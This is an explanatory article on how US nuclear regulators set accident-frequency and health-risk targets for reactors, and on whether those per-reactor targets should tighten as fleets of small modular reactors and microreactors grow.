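# Safety targets for small modular reactors and microreactors built in large numbers

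## How safety targets are set for a single reactor

A nuclear safety target is a numerical limit on how often a reactor may have a serious accident, or on how much risk its accidents may add for people nearby. In the United States, the main targets come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. The best known is that a reactor's fuel should be severely damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The NRC set these targets in the 1980s and 1990s with large power stations in mind. Companies now want to build much smaller reactors in factories and install them by the hundred or the thousand, so a limit for one reactor may no longer be enough.

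A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its fuel. The fragments are intensely radioactive and keep producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats, breaks up or melts, and releases the fragments. Conventional plants have a containment, a thick building of steel and concrete, to keep them from escaping outside. A public disaster usually happens only if the fuel is damaged and the containment also fails. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of the fuel melted but the containment largely held.

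### How engineers estimate accident frequencies

Engineers count accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Ten reactors running for five years make 50 reactor-years, as do 50 reactors running for one year.

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. Large release frequency (LRF) covers only those accidents in which the containment also fails or is bypassed and a large amount of radioactive material escapes. Large early release frequency (LERF) covers only the large releases that happen before people living nearby can get away, so that some of them might die of radiation sickness soon afterwards. For any one plant, CDF is the largest of the three numbers and LERF the smallest.

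Such events are too rare for an operator to measure their frequency directly, so engineers use a model called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to list the ways an accident could unfold and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. The method for power reactors dates from the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in 1975. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, earlier designers chose a set of hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and built in enough protection to cope. They did not calculate the remaining risk.

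A single accident sequence shows how the arithmetic works. The figures here are illustrative and describe no real plant. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electric grid once in 25 years, or 0.04 times per reactor-year. This is the initiating event. The plant now depends on two emergency diesel generators, and both fail 2 times in 1,000. A pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can still deliver cooling water without electricity, but it fails 5 times in 100. The crew then has a few hours to restore power before the fuel overheats, and in one case out of four they run out of time. The frequency of the whole sequence is the product:

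0.04 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.000001

Suppose an accident sequence is expected to damage the core 10⁻⁶ times per reactor-year, or once in a million years of operation. If the containment then fails in one out of ten such accidents, the sequence adds 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the plant's large release frequency (LRF).

Each probability in the chain has to account for the failures before it. If each diesel generator failed 2 times in 100, and the two failed independently, both would fail only 4 times in 10,000. The example uses a figure five times as high because the generators share a design, a fuel supply and a maintenance crew, so whatever disables one may disable the other. Much of the difficulty of a PRA is in estimating probabilities like this one.

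A full PRA repeats the exercise for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and many other starting points, and adds up the results. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage and so gives the CDF. Level 2 follows the radioactive material out through the containment. Level 3 then accounts for wind, evacuation and radiation doses to estimate deaths.

### The 1986 safety goals

For most of its early history, the American nuclear regulator did not explicitly state how safe was safe enough. A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to do so. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the NRC's work, drafted a trial set of goals in 1980. The NRC published its own proposal in 1982, began a two-year trial of a revised version in 1983, and issued the final policy statement in August 1986.

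The statement begins with two qualitative goals. The first is that people who live near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The second is that the risk to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or lower than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The Commission then adopted two numerical limits, the quantitative health objectives (QHOs), to judge whether plants met those goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from an accident at the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

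Turning these into frequencies takes one multiplication each, which White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, sets out for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group. The NRC put an American's yearly risk of death by accident at about 5 in 10,000, roughly half of it from motor vehicles, and the yearly risk of death from cancer at about 2 in 1,000:

Prompt death: 0.001 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 5×10⁻⁷ per year

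Cancer death: 0.001 × 2×10⁻³ = 2×10⁻⁶ per year

A plant's accidents may add at most one chance in two million per year of prompt death and one in 500,000 of death from cancer. These limits are based on death rates from the 1970s. By 2022 the accidental death rate had risen to 6.8×10⁻⁴ per year, largely because of drug overdoses, which arguably should not count among the accidents Americans generally face. The cancer death rate had fallen to 1.4×10⁻³. Updating either rate would shift its limit by about a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any probabilistic risk assessment.

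The Commission chose 0.1% because it thought the ratio low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but it did not regard a higher ratio as automatically unacceptable. Neither objective covers land contamination, although NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how large a loss this could be for a society.

There is a more basic mismatch between the goal for society as a whole and its numerical counterpart, the cancer limit. The limit applies to the average person within ten miles. In 1985 the advisory committee pointed out that this made it a limit on individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people an accident affects. The limit is the same for a plant beside a city as for one in a desert, and it doesn't change with the number of plants in a country.

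Earlier drafts had limited deaths in proportion to the electricity supplied. In 1980 the committee proposed holding expected cancer deaths below two for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what one large plant generates in a year. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed less than 0.1 deaths per year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Under such limits, the total number of deaths allowed does not depend on how many reactors supply the electricity, and a 1-megawatt reactor would have been allowed a thousandth as many as a 1,000-megawatt one. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

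The Commission intended the QHOs for judging its regulations in general, and plants have never had to meet them to get a licence under the NRC's traditional rules. In 1990 the Commission wrote that PRA results were still too uncertain for such figures to serve as licensing standards. The policy statement has not changed since 1986.

### From health limits to working targets

Checking a plant directly against the QHOs requires a Level 3 PRA, which needs data on local weather and population and an estimate of how fast people would evacuate. For everyday decisions, the NRC uses limits on accident frequency as stand-ins for the limits on deaths, because engineers can calculate accident frequency from the plant itself.

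The stand-in for the prompt-death limit is a LERF below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. To derive it, NRC staff took a detailed PRA of the Surry plant in Virginia and picked out a very bad early release, one in which the containment fails before people can leave. In that accident a person near the plant would die promptly with a probability of about 0.03. If every large early release were as deadly, the highest tolerable frequency would be

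5×10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03 = 1.7×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year

and the staff rounded this down to 10⁻⁵.

The staff treated the cancer limit the same way. In the worst case in the Surry study, a person within ten miles had a 0.004 probability of a fatal cancer. Dividing the limit of 2×10⁻⁶ by this probability gives 5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The staff assumed that the containment always fails, so that every core damage accident becomes a large release, and rounded down again to reach the familiar target of a CDF below 10⁻⁴.

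The stand-in targets are more cautious than the limits on deaths require, for several reasons. In each derivation, a single worst-case accident represents all the others. White shows that in Surry's results, the accident behind the LERF target contributed about 8% of the plant's prompt-death risk, and the accident behind the CDF target contributed about 0.2% of its cancer risk. Surry's estimated prompt-death risk from all accidents was about 1.6×10⁻⁸ per year, roughly one-thirtieth of the limit, and its cancer risk was roughly one-thousandth of the limit for cancer. Rounding adds a little more margin, as does the assumption that containment always fails, since the NRC expects newer water-cooled designs to keep the probability of failure below one in ten.

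This degree of caution is specific to large reactors. Surry's reactor produces 2,441 megawatts of heat, and the conditional probabilities of 0.03 and 0.004 reflect the amount of radioactive material in a core of that size. For a reactor a few hundred times smaller, the same targets would be far stricter than the QHOs require. This is one reason the NRC's newer licensing route, Part 53, leaves applicants to propose their own risk measure.

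The advisory committee had proposed the figure of 10⁻⁴ in 1980, before this derivation, as a goal for large-scale melting of fuel. The Commission included it in its drafts of 1982 and 1983, left it out of the final policy statement, and brought it back in 1990 as a benchmark for preventing accidents. The Surry calculation is better read as a check that 10⁻⁴ is strict enough to satisfy the cancer limit at a large plant.

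The LRF target dates from the 1986 statement, in which the Commission proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It did not define "large". Staff spent several years trying to define it, and one candidate was any release that might kill someone outside the plant. By 1993 they had concluded that, at a frequency of 10⁻⁶, any definition they could write would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs, and the Commission let them stop. The 10⁻⁶ target was still used for new designs. For its advanced boiling-water reactor, for example, General Electric avoided the missing definition by choosing a radiation dose well below anything that could count as large and showing that the reactor would exceed it less than once in a million years. Since 2012 the NRC's policy has been to switch a new plant from LRF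 to LERF by the time it first loads fuel.

| Measure | Target | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death, within 1 mile | below 5×10⁻⁷ per year | Health objective |
| Risk of cancer death, within 10 miles | below 2×10⁻⁶ per year | Health objective |
| CDF | below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Stand-in for the cancer limit |
| LERF | below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | Stand-in for the prompt-death limit, operating plants |
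| LRF | below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | Guideline for new designs |

Designers have often aimed lower than these figures. For the large reactors of the 1990s, the American utilities' research institute and General Electric both chose a target CDF of 10⁻⁵. The Commission welcomed this target but declined in 1990 to make it a requirement. According to the NRC history, estimates for new designs are now at most a tenth of those for operating plants.

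### Small reactors and the plans to build many of them

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, compared with roughly 1,000 for a typical large reactor, and its builders make most of it in a factory as modules for assembly on site. A microreactor is much smaller. The Idaho National Laboratory sets the upper limit at 50 megawatts, but many designs produce only one or a few, and some would fit on a truck.

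The industry's plans for the smallest reactors are closer to selling generators than to building power stations. In *Regulation of Rapid High-Volume Deployable Reactors in Remote Applications* (2024), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear trade association, describes a model in which manufacturers would produce hundreds to thousands of units for customers such as oil and gas fields, mines and chemical works. Some manufacturers would build reactors before anyone had ordered them. A unit would start producing energy within 180 days of the customer choosing a site, and regulation would account for less than 1% of its costs. Some units would have no operators on site and would be monitored from a remote centre. The institute argues that these reactors hold so little radioactive material that they have more in common with university research reactors than with commercial power plants.

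Plans for microreactors are well ahead of construction. In August 2026 the US Army chose five companies for its Janus program, which aims to put privately owned microreactors on military bases. The contracts are worth up to a total of $2.2 billion, and the Army expects them, with private money, to lead to more than 20 reactors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). An executive order requires the first to be running by the end of September 2028, and the Army, not the NRC, will regulate it. Jeff Waksman, the Army official in charge of energy and installations, said the five companies would not all meet that date but thought one could, according to MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program*. He also told reporters that nobody had yet built a fully operational commercial microreactor and that nobody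 knew what one would cost, according to Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026).

Of the five companies, Radiant, based in California, has gone furthest towards mass production. Its Kaleidos reactor generates about 1 megawatt of electricity from 3 megawatts of heat and fits in a shipping container. Radiant says the reactor runs for up to five years on one load of fuel, after which the company takes it away to refuel it. Radiant has agreed to supply 15 units under Janus by 2030 and 20 to Equinix, a data-centre operator, with the first deliveries in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant expands facilities to support microreactor deployment* (2026). It plans to make hundreds of units a year at its Tennessee factory once the site is fully running, but the NRC was still reviewing the site's licence application in November 2026, according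 to TecnoAndroid's *Radiant Kaleidos, il microreattore su camion previsto dal 2028*.

The first Kaleidos stands in a test building at the Idaho National Laboratory. The US Department of Energy, which authorises the tests there, approved the reactor's full safety analysis in October 2026 and has since cleared Radiant to prepare for loading fuel, according to a report on a Russian technology site, *В США готовят к запуску портативный ядерный реактор Kaleidos* (2026). After a test at zero power, engineers will raise the output in steps and then try to run the reactor at full power for at least 150 hours without operator intervention. Another Janus company, Antares, sustained a chain reaction at zero power in a test reactor in June 2026, the Department of Energy announced. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* that in October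 the NRC finalised a rule letting applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from Energy Department and military projects.

Every target in this section applies to one reactor or one plant, regardless of how many are built, although the agreements so far cover dozens of reactors and the factories are meant to build hundreds a year. Two early proposals were based on the whole fleet. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum defended a limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, arguing that with the number of reactors then expected, an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades. The General Atomic Company tied the same figure to the projected lifetime of the entire American nuclear program. The NRC's targets kept the 10⁻⁴ but did not link it to the size of the fleet, so they don't specify how many accidents a year would be acceptable from all reactors together,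 or whether the limit for each reactor should change as the fleet grows.

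## The case for tightening the target as the fleet grows

People who favour a stricter target for a larger fleet argue that accidents become more frequent as reactors are added, even if each reactor is equally safe. If each of N reactors has a core damage frequency of f per reactor-year, the fleet will average N × f core damage accidents a year. At the usual target of 10⁻⁴, a hundred reactors would average one accident per century and a thousand would average one per decade. Supporters of this view therefore think a country should first decide how many accidents it will tolerate from all its reactors together, and then derive the limit for each reactor.

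### From one reactor to a fleet

The reactors need not be alike, because a fleet's accident frequency is the sum of its reactors' individual frequencies. NRC staff worked out this sum for the United States in a guide to risk assessment written after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Plant owners' estimates averaged about 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which for roughly 100 reactors gives 5×10⁻³ a year, or one accident in 200 years. The total from mid-1990s estimates was twice as high. The staff attributed the drop partly to improvements at the plants and partly to better models.

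The chance of at least one accident somewhere in the fleet within T years is

1 − exp(−N × f × T)

The term exp(−N × f × T) is the probability of no accident if accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. Accidents would not be independent if the reactors shared a design flaw.

Lochbaum (2015) did this calculation for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, in *New, Renewed, and Subsequent Nuclear Reactor Risks*. With 100 reactors at 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one accident is 33% over 40 years, the length of a first operating licence, and 55% over 80 years, as long as some owners hope to run their plants. At 10⁻⁵ the chances are 3.9% and 7.7%, but Lochbaum considered that frequency speculative. He also used the actual American record, one meltdown in about 3,100 reactor-years, and got 72.5% over 40 years. A single accident is weak evidence for a rate, however.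 When NRC staff made a similar estimate from Three Mile Island, their range for the true frequency was 10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁴.

The same relation, turned round, gives a target for each reactor. Let B be the fleet accident budget, the number of accidents a year that a country accepts from all its reactors together. Then

f = B ÷ N

The table uses a budget of one core damage accident per century, so B is 0.01.

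| Reactors in the fleet | Accidents per year if each stays at 10⁻⁴ | Chance of at least one in 20 years | Per-unit target that keeps to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 18% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 86% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1 | virtually certain | 10⁻⁶ |

If every reactor meets the target in the last column, the chance of an accident within 20 years is 18% for each of the three fleets. The budget is a judgement about what a society will tolerate. The Atomic Industrial Forum's standard of one accident like Three Mile Island every several decades was looser than the budget in the table.

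Existing reactors use up part of any fleet-wide accident budget. If the American fleet accounts for 0.005 accidents a year, a budget of 0.01 leaves 0.005 for everything built later. That allows 5×10⁻⁶ a year for each of 1,000 new units, or 5×10⁻⁷ for each of 10,000.

A regulator would also have to guess the fleet size N in advance, since a design approved for a fleet of 100 may be expensive to improve once 1,000 are operating. Past guesses have been poor. *Wrestling with Regulation* (Mariotte, 1986), an article critical of the industry, reports that experts in the early 1970s expected 2,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century. By 1986 the projection was below 120. Limiting the fleet to one accident per century would have required an accident frequency of 5×10⁻⁶ per reactor per year on the first forecast and about 8×10⁻⁵ on the second. A regulator who believed the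 first forecast would therefore have required reactors about seventeen times safer than necessary to meet that limit.

### Accidents per unit of energy

The number of reactors also depends on their size. A thousand megawatts can come from one large reactor, from 13 modules of 77 megawatts (the size of the American company NuScale's design) or from 1,000 units of 1 megawatt. The next table applies this to 100,000 megawatts, about the capacity of the American fleet, and assumes that all units run for the same share of the year.

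| Size of unit | Units needed for 100,000 megawatts | Accidents per year at 10⁻⁴ each | Per-unit target for one accident per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | 100 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 77 megawatts | 1,300 | 0.13 | 7.7×10⁻⁶ |
| 1 megawatt | 100,000 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ |

Holding accidents per megawatt constant makes the target proportional to the reactor's power, so a unit half the size must have half the accident frequency. The 1980 and 1981 proposals similarly limited deaths in proportion to electricity. Such a limit doesn't cap the total, so if nuclear output triples, the number of accidents allowed triples unless the regulator cuts the limit per megawatt to a third.

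Comparing reactors by energy makes sense where small units replace large ones, as they would if a utility bought 13 modules instead of one big reactor. It makes less sense for remote mines. Suppose 1,000 one-megawatt units replace diesel generators at mines and oil fields. Matching a large plant's accident rate per megawatt would limit each unit to 10⁻⁷ accidents a year. But these units replace no large reactor, and dividing the 0.005 accidents a year left in the American budget among them would allow each one 5×10⁻⁶, fifty times as much. An applicant would find it much harder to show that a reactor meets the stricter limit.

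### Forecasts for growing fleets

Engineers were multiplying accident rates by fleet sizes well before the NRC had numerical safety goals. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to update a study of how bad a reactor accident could be. The new results were worse because reactors had grown, so the commission also paid for an estimate of how likely such an accident was. According to a historical paper from the American Nuclear Society, the contractor had little operating data and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. If the true rate was that high, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, based on judgement, failure data and system diagrams, was far more optimistic.

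In 1973 the commission's regulatory staff suggested a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for accidents that exceeded the radiation doses in its siting rules, according to the NRC history of the safety goals. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean less than one such accident in 1,000 years.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the frequency of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. It also considered a fleet of 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, but rejected multiplying the per-reactor frequency by 1,000 because that would assume that the reactors of the next 25 years would be no safer than those of 1975. It argued that cars and aircraft had become safer per unit as their numbers grew, and that plants then under construction already looked better than the ones it had analysed.

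To keep the chance of a melt at 1 in 200 per year, a fleet of 1,000 would need reactors ten times safer than those of 1975. The team expected experience to bring improvement, but a fixed target doesn't require it. Later American estimates improved by less than tenfold. The NRC's estimated total risk of a melt across the fleet halved between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, partly because the models changed.

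Two years after Three Mile Island, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in *The future of nuclear energy* (Weinberg, 1981) that a major commitment to nuclear power was possible only if the probability of a plant-disabling accident fell further and the public could accept relatively remote risks to health. The first condition covers any accident that disables the plant, even if nobody outside receives a harmful dose. Weinberg counted about 500 large reactors worldwide that were running or due to start soon. At the rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*, a fleet that size would have a core melt about once in 40 years.

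The best-known American forecast dates from 1985. In POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, an NRC commissioner of that year accuses the agency's majority of hostility to its own mission. The commissioner's complaint cites the Commission's own view that there was about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident in the next 20 years. In the Los Angeles Times' *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, an opinion article published after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the writer put the chance of a core meltdown among the 100 American plants at about 45% over the same span, on the strength of safety analyses of several plants. The fleet formula gives the accident rate behind this figure:

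f = −ln(1 − 0.45) ÷ (100 × 20) = 3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

This is three times the 10⁻⁴ target and six times the 1975 estimate. With every plant at 10⁻⁴, the chance would have been 18%.

No American reactor melted down in the following 20 years. The forecast put the chance of a meltdown at 45%, so this outcome was slightly more likely than not and does little to show that the forecast was wrong. A better reason to doubt the forecast is that estimates for individual American plants differ by more than a factor of ten, which makes the average of a few studies an unreliable guide to a hundred plants. The NRC itself advised considerable caution about averages from its 1985 estimates when it replied in 1990 to a letter about the likelihood of a severe core melt in the next decade.

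Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MIT, set an explicit budget for the whole world in their 2003 study *The Future of Nuclear Power*. They examined a scenario in which nuclear capacity grew from 360 to 1,000 gigawatts by the middle of the century. Between 2005 and 2055 the world's reactors would then run for about 40,000 reactor-years, the equivalent of 800 reactors operating throughout. At 10⁻⁴ this gives

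40,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 4 core damage accidents

The researchers expected about four core damage accidents and wanted one at most, so they recommended a tenfold cut in core damage frequency, to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Designers of advanced water-cooled reactors said they had already achieved this. The cut would lower the expected number of accidents to 0.4 and the chance of at least one from 98% to 33%. If the researchers had used the American record up to 2002, one core damage accident in 2,679 reactor-years, they would have expected about 15 accidents instead of four.

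According to Physics Today's *MIT study sees nuclear power as green weapon against global warming*, the MIT standard was less than one serious release of radioactivity in 50 years from all fuel cycle activity, including plants that reprocess used fuel. For reactors alone, this standard doesn't require a tenfold cut. The researchers assumed that containment fails in about one core damage accident in ten, so four accidents would produce only 0.4 releases on average. The cut is necessary only if accidents in which the containment holds also count.

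### What one accident does to the rest of the industry

The MIT researchers had reasons to count contained accidents. A core damage accident destroys a plant worth billions of dollars and may leave the area short of electricity. It also erodes public confidence, and governments may respond by closing other plants or forbidding new ones. All of this can happen without anyone outside the plant being hurt. Replying to an August 1985 letter about core melt estimates, the NRC pointed out that a single short-term death was less likely than a core melt. That is much less reassuring to people who think the next core melt will halt the industry than to people concerned with deaths.

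If an accident at one plant can lead to the closure of others, every reactor owner depends on all the other owners to run their plants well, and the number of plants that could be badly run grows with the fleet. But the risk to a person living beside one particular plant doesn't depend on how many reactors there are elsewhere.

Three Mile Island is the usual example of an accident that did great damage without a large release. NRC staff estimated that 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine escaped, compared with 1.2 million at Chernobyl. But the accident's role in the industry's decline is hard to isolate. Mariotte, a critic of nuclear power, thought it "only hastened" a collapse that had other causes, including construction costs, operating problems and public opposition. By the early 1980s, building a plant cost two or three times a sum that had seemed spectacular four years earlier.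 The accident also did not stop the plants that utilities already had or were finishing, and the number of operating reactors in the United States rose from about 50 in 1975 to about 100 in 1986.

Fukushima had a clearer effect. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and ran none from September 2013 to August 2015, although most had come through the earthquake and tsunami without core damage. Germany, which faces no comparable tsunami risk, shut eight reactors within months and closed its last three in 2023. China suspended approvals for new plants but resumed them in 2012, and France and the United States kept most of their reactors running. Before Fukushima, Bodansky (2004) listed accidents among the main influences on nuclear power's future, but found no simple explanation for why similar countries had made different choices. For example, Italy gave up nuclear power while France was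 expanding it, and Swiss voters chose to keep their reactors while neighbouring Austria had none.

Most accidents that damage fuel have had no such effect anywhere. In a 2011 count that NRC staff cite, the physicist Thomas Cochran found 11 of these accidents in reactors that had at some point supplied a grid. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors account for five. Few people outside the field have heard of the other six, two of which happened at Saint-Laurent in France. The second was in 1980, and France brought most of its present reactors into service afterwards.

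The record suggests that a major accident can idle a whole country's reactors for years, including those that were never in danger, but not that one accident anywhere stops the industry everywhere. The risk of a national shutdown is still a reason to limit the number of such accidents as well as the harm from each, though it applies mainly to accidents that the public regards as major.

### Whether a microreactor accident counts as one accident

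One objection is that a core damage accident in a one-megawatt reactor is less severe than one in a large plant. As the nuclear engineer Nick Touran explains, the heat that a reactor keeps producing after shutdown is proportional to its power, and the amount of radioactive material it holds is roughly proportional too. A smaller core is therefore easier to keep cool, and if it melts anyway, less material can escape. The table for 100,000 megawatts compares ten accidents a year in microreactors with one per century in large plants without accounting for this difference in severity.

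Touran (2026), in *What are Microreactors?*, accepts that a single small reactor may deserve lighter regulation. But he thinks that 1,000 microreactors built in place of one large reactor should together release no more radioactivity than it would, so each must be about 1,000 times safer. By that measure, the smaller core may provide the whole factor of 1,000 with no reduction in accident frequency. If a microreactor holds a thousandth of the radioactive material and has accidents as often as the large plant, its expected release is already a thousandth as large. A tighter frequency target follows only if an accident has some consequence that does not shrink with the reactor.

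At least one early proposal supports the opposite view. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee wanted to give extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths by raising the number of deaths to the power 1.2. On that scale, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents that kill one person each count as 1,000 in total. Anyone who shares the committee's judgement has a reason to prefer many small reactors to a few large ones, even if the small ones have more accidents.

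Public reaction does not follow the size of the release. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, complains in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* that the few accidents so far have been "spectacular and newsworthy" but of little consequence. Such an accident can still turn voters and investors against nuclear power. Three Mile Island released almost no iodine, yet its bad reputation has lasted more than four decades.

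Three Mile Island was a large reactor, though, and in 1979 nobody outside the plant could be sure how much radioactive material would escape. People had reason to fear a disaster that a truck-sized unit could not cause. The nearest precedent for a microreactor accident is SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho meant for remote radar stations. In January 1961 an operator pulled a control rod too far out and the reactor exploded, killing all three men on duty. The Army still started up small reactors in Wyoming and Antarctica in 1962, and American utilities ordered dozens of large plants later in the decade.

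SL-1 stood on an isolated government site at a time when there was little organised opposition to nuclear power. If one reactor in a large commercial fleet of microreactors melted, its owner would have to persuade the neighbours of every other unit that their reactor was safe. In a fleet of 10,000 units, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of melting per year, owners would have to do that about once a year.

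## The case for a fixed target for each plant

American regulators have held every reactor to the same targets, however many others exist. The NRC's health limits cap the risk of death that a plant may add for people nearby, and regulators reason that a reactor a thousand miles away adds nothing to that risk. The prompt-death limit applies even to a reactor at a remote mine with no neighbours, because the NRC assumes in such cases that somebody lives one mile away.

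A target that tightens as the fleet grows protects neighbours unequally. A regulator with a budget of one accident per century could license the first 100 reactors at 10⁻⁴ a year each, but would want 10⁻⁶ from new ones once the fleet reached 10,000. People living beside the later reactors would get a hundred times more protection than those beside the early ones, although an accident would hurt both groups in the same way.

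Besides considering individual risk, the Commission undertook in its 1986 policy statement to pursue reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe core damage accident. Its reason was that such accidents can erode public confidence and destabilise the industry even when nobody outside the plant is hurt. That aim covers the whole fleet, and a fixed target of 10⁻⁴ cannot achieve it for a thousand reactors. The Commission never attached a number to the aim, so the aim has had little influence on the limits for individual plants.

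### Electricity and the harm it replaces

Each new reactor also supplies electricity that would otherwise come from another source, which may harm people too. In 1980, regulators saw coal as the competitor. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours.

A one-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time generates about 8 million kilowatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal power, it prevents between 0.008 and 0.16 deaths a year on that estimate. At a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, its accidents would cancel out even the lower figure only if they killed about 80 people each on average:

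0.008 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 80

This is very unlikely for a core with about a thousandth of a large reactor's radioactive material. The balance between accidents and deaths prevented stays the same as the fleet grows. Over a decade, a thousand such units would average one core damage accident and prevent 80 to 1,600 deaths from coal pollution. If a regulator stopped at 100 units to limit accidents, the other 900 units' worth of electricity would still come from coal.

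The result depends heavily on what the reactor replaces. Coal plants in 1980 had weaker pollution controls than modern ones, and a microreactor today is more likely to replace diesel generators at a mine or gas turbines at a data centre. A reactor built instead of a wind farm would prevent almost no pollution. In 1986 the advisory committee was divided over whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors, and the Commission kept the looser wording, "comparable to or less than".

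The benefit also grows with the energy supplied, not with the number of reactors. Strictly, the argument therefore supports a fixed number of deaths per kilowatt-hour. This is equivalent to a fixed accident frequency for each reactor only if the harm from an accident falls in proportion to the reactor's output.

### Later buyers and earlier sales

A fleet budget can also shut out reactors that are safer than the ones already running. Suppose a country allows 0.01 core damage accidents a year and already has 1,000 units, each with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. Those units use up the whole budget, so the next customer cannot buy even a reactor that is ten times safer unless owners improve or close some of the old ones.

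The advisory committee faced this problem on a smaller scale in 2005, when it considered new reactors at existing sites. In *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (Wallis, 2005), the committee expected a new plant to add much less risk than the older plants beside it. It still advised the NRC not to approve new plants at any site that already exceeded the health limits, and to leave existing sites alone where nobody proposed a new plant.

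Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, dissented. They pointed out that their colleagues would accept any number of old plants at a site but not the addition of a safer one. They also thought the advice ignored that the old plants would eventually close. They were right that the rule would sometimes block the safer option, but it does protect the neighbours, whose risk rises with every reactor added, however safe.

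One strict target from the start would treat early and late buyers alike. But the regulator would again have to guess the size of the fleet, and if it guessed too high, the first buyers would pay to meet a stricter target than necessary.

### Several modules at one plant

A fixed target for each reactor becomes a problem when many reactors share a site, because people nearby bear their combined risk. For decades this hardly mattered, and NRC staff assessed risk for each reactor separately, regardless of its size or how many were at the site. In *Second Status Paper on the Staff's Proposed Regulatory Structure for New Plant Licensing*, Reyes (2005), then the agency's senior manager, noted that no site had more than three licensed reactors. By then, developers were proposing plants with up to eight small modules in place of one large reactor, and the Commission had asked for options.

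If a limit applies to the whole plant and accidents affect one module at a time, the limit for each of n modules is 1/n of the plant's limit. The table applies this to plants of 1, 6 and 12 modules.

| Modules sharing the limit | Core damage frequency allowed for each | Added prompt-death risk allowed from each | Added cancer-death risk allowed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ per year | 5×10⁻⁷ per year | 2×10⁻⁶ per year |
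| 6 | 1.7×10⁻⁵ | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 3.3×10⁻⁷ |
| 12 | 8.3×10⁻⁶ | 4.2×10⁻⁸ | 1.7×10⁻⁷ |

The two kinds of limit affect small modules very differently. Take twelve modules that each produce a tenth as much heat as the Surry reactor. In a module's worst accident, a person within ten miles would have about a 0.0004 chance of a fatal cancer, a tenth of the figure for Surry. If every module has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, the plant adds

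12 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.0004 = 4.8×10⁻⁷ per year

to that person's risk of dying of cancer, about a quarter of the limit. The modules meet the health limit easily without being any safer than a large reactor. But the same plant has a core damage frequency of 1.2×10⁻³, twelve times the usual target. Whether a modular plant needs safer reactors therefore depends mostly on whether the regulator divides the core damage target among them.

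Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed on the health limits but not on core damage. According to the committee's *Options and Recommendations for Policy Issues Related to Licensing Non-Light Water Reactor Designs* (2004), the health limits apply to the whole site, including stored spent fuel. NRC staff wanted to divide the core damage target by the number of modules as well. Some members supported this because they considered a core damage accident very undesirable even if it harms nobody. They thought it unacceptable for one site to have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ while another, with 20 modules, had a frequency 20 times as high.

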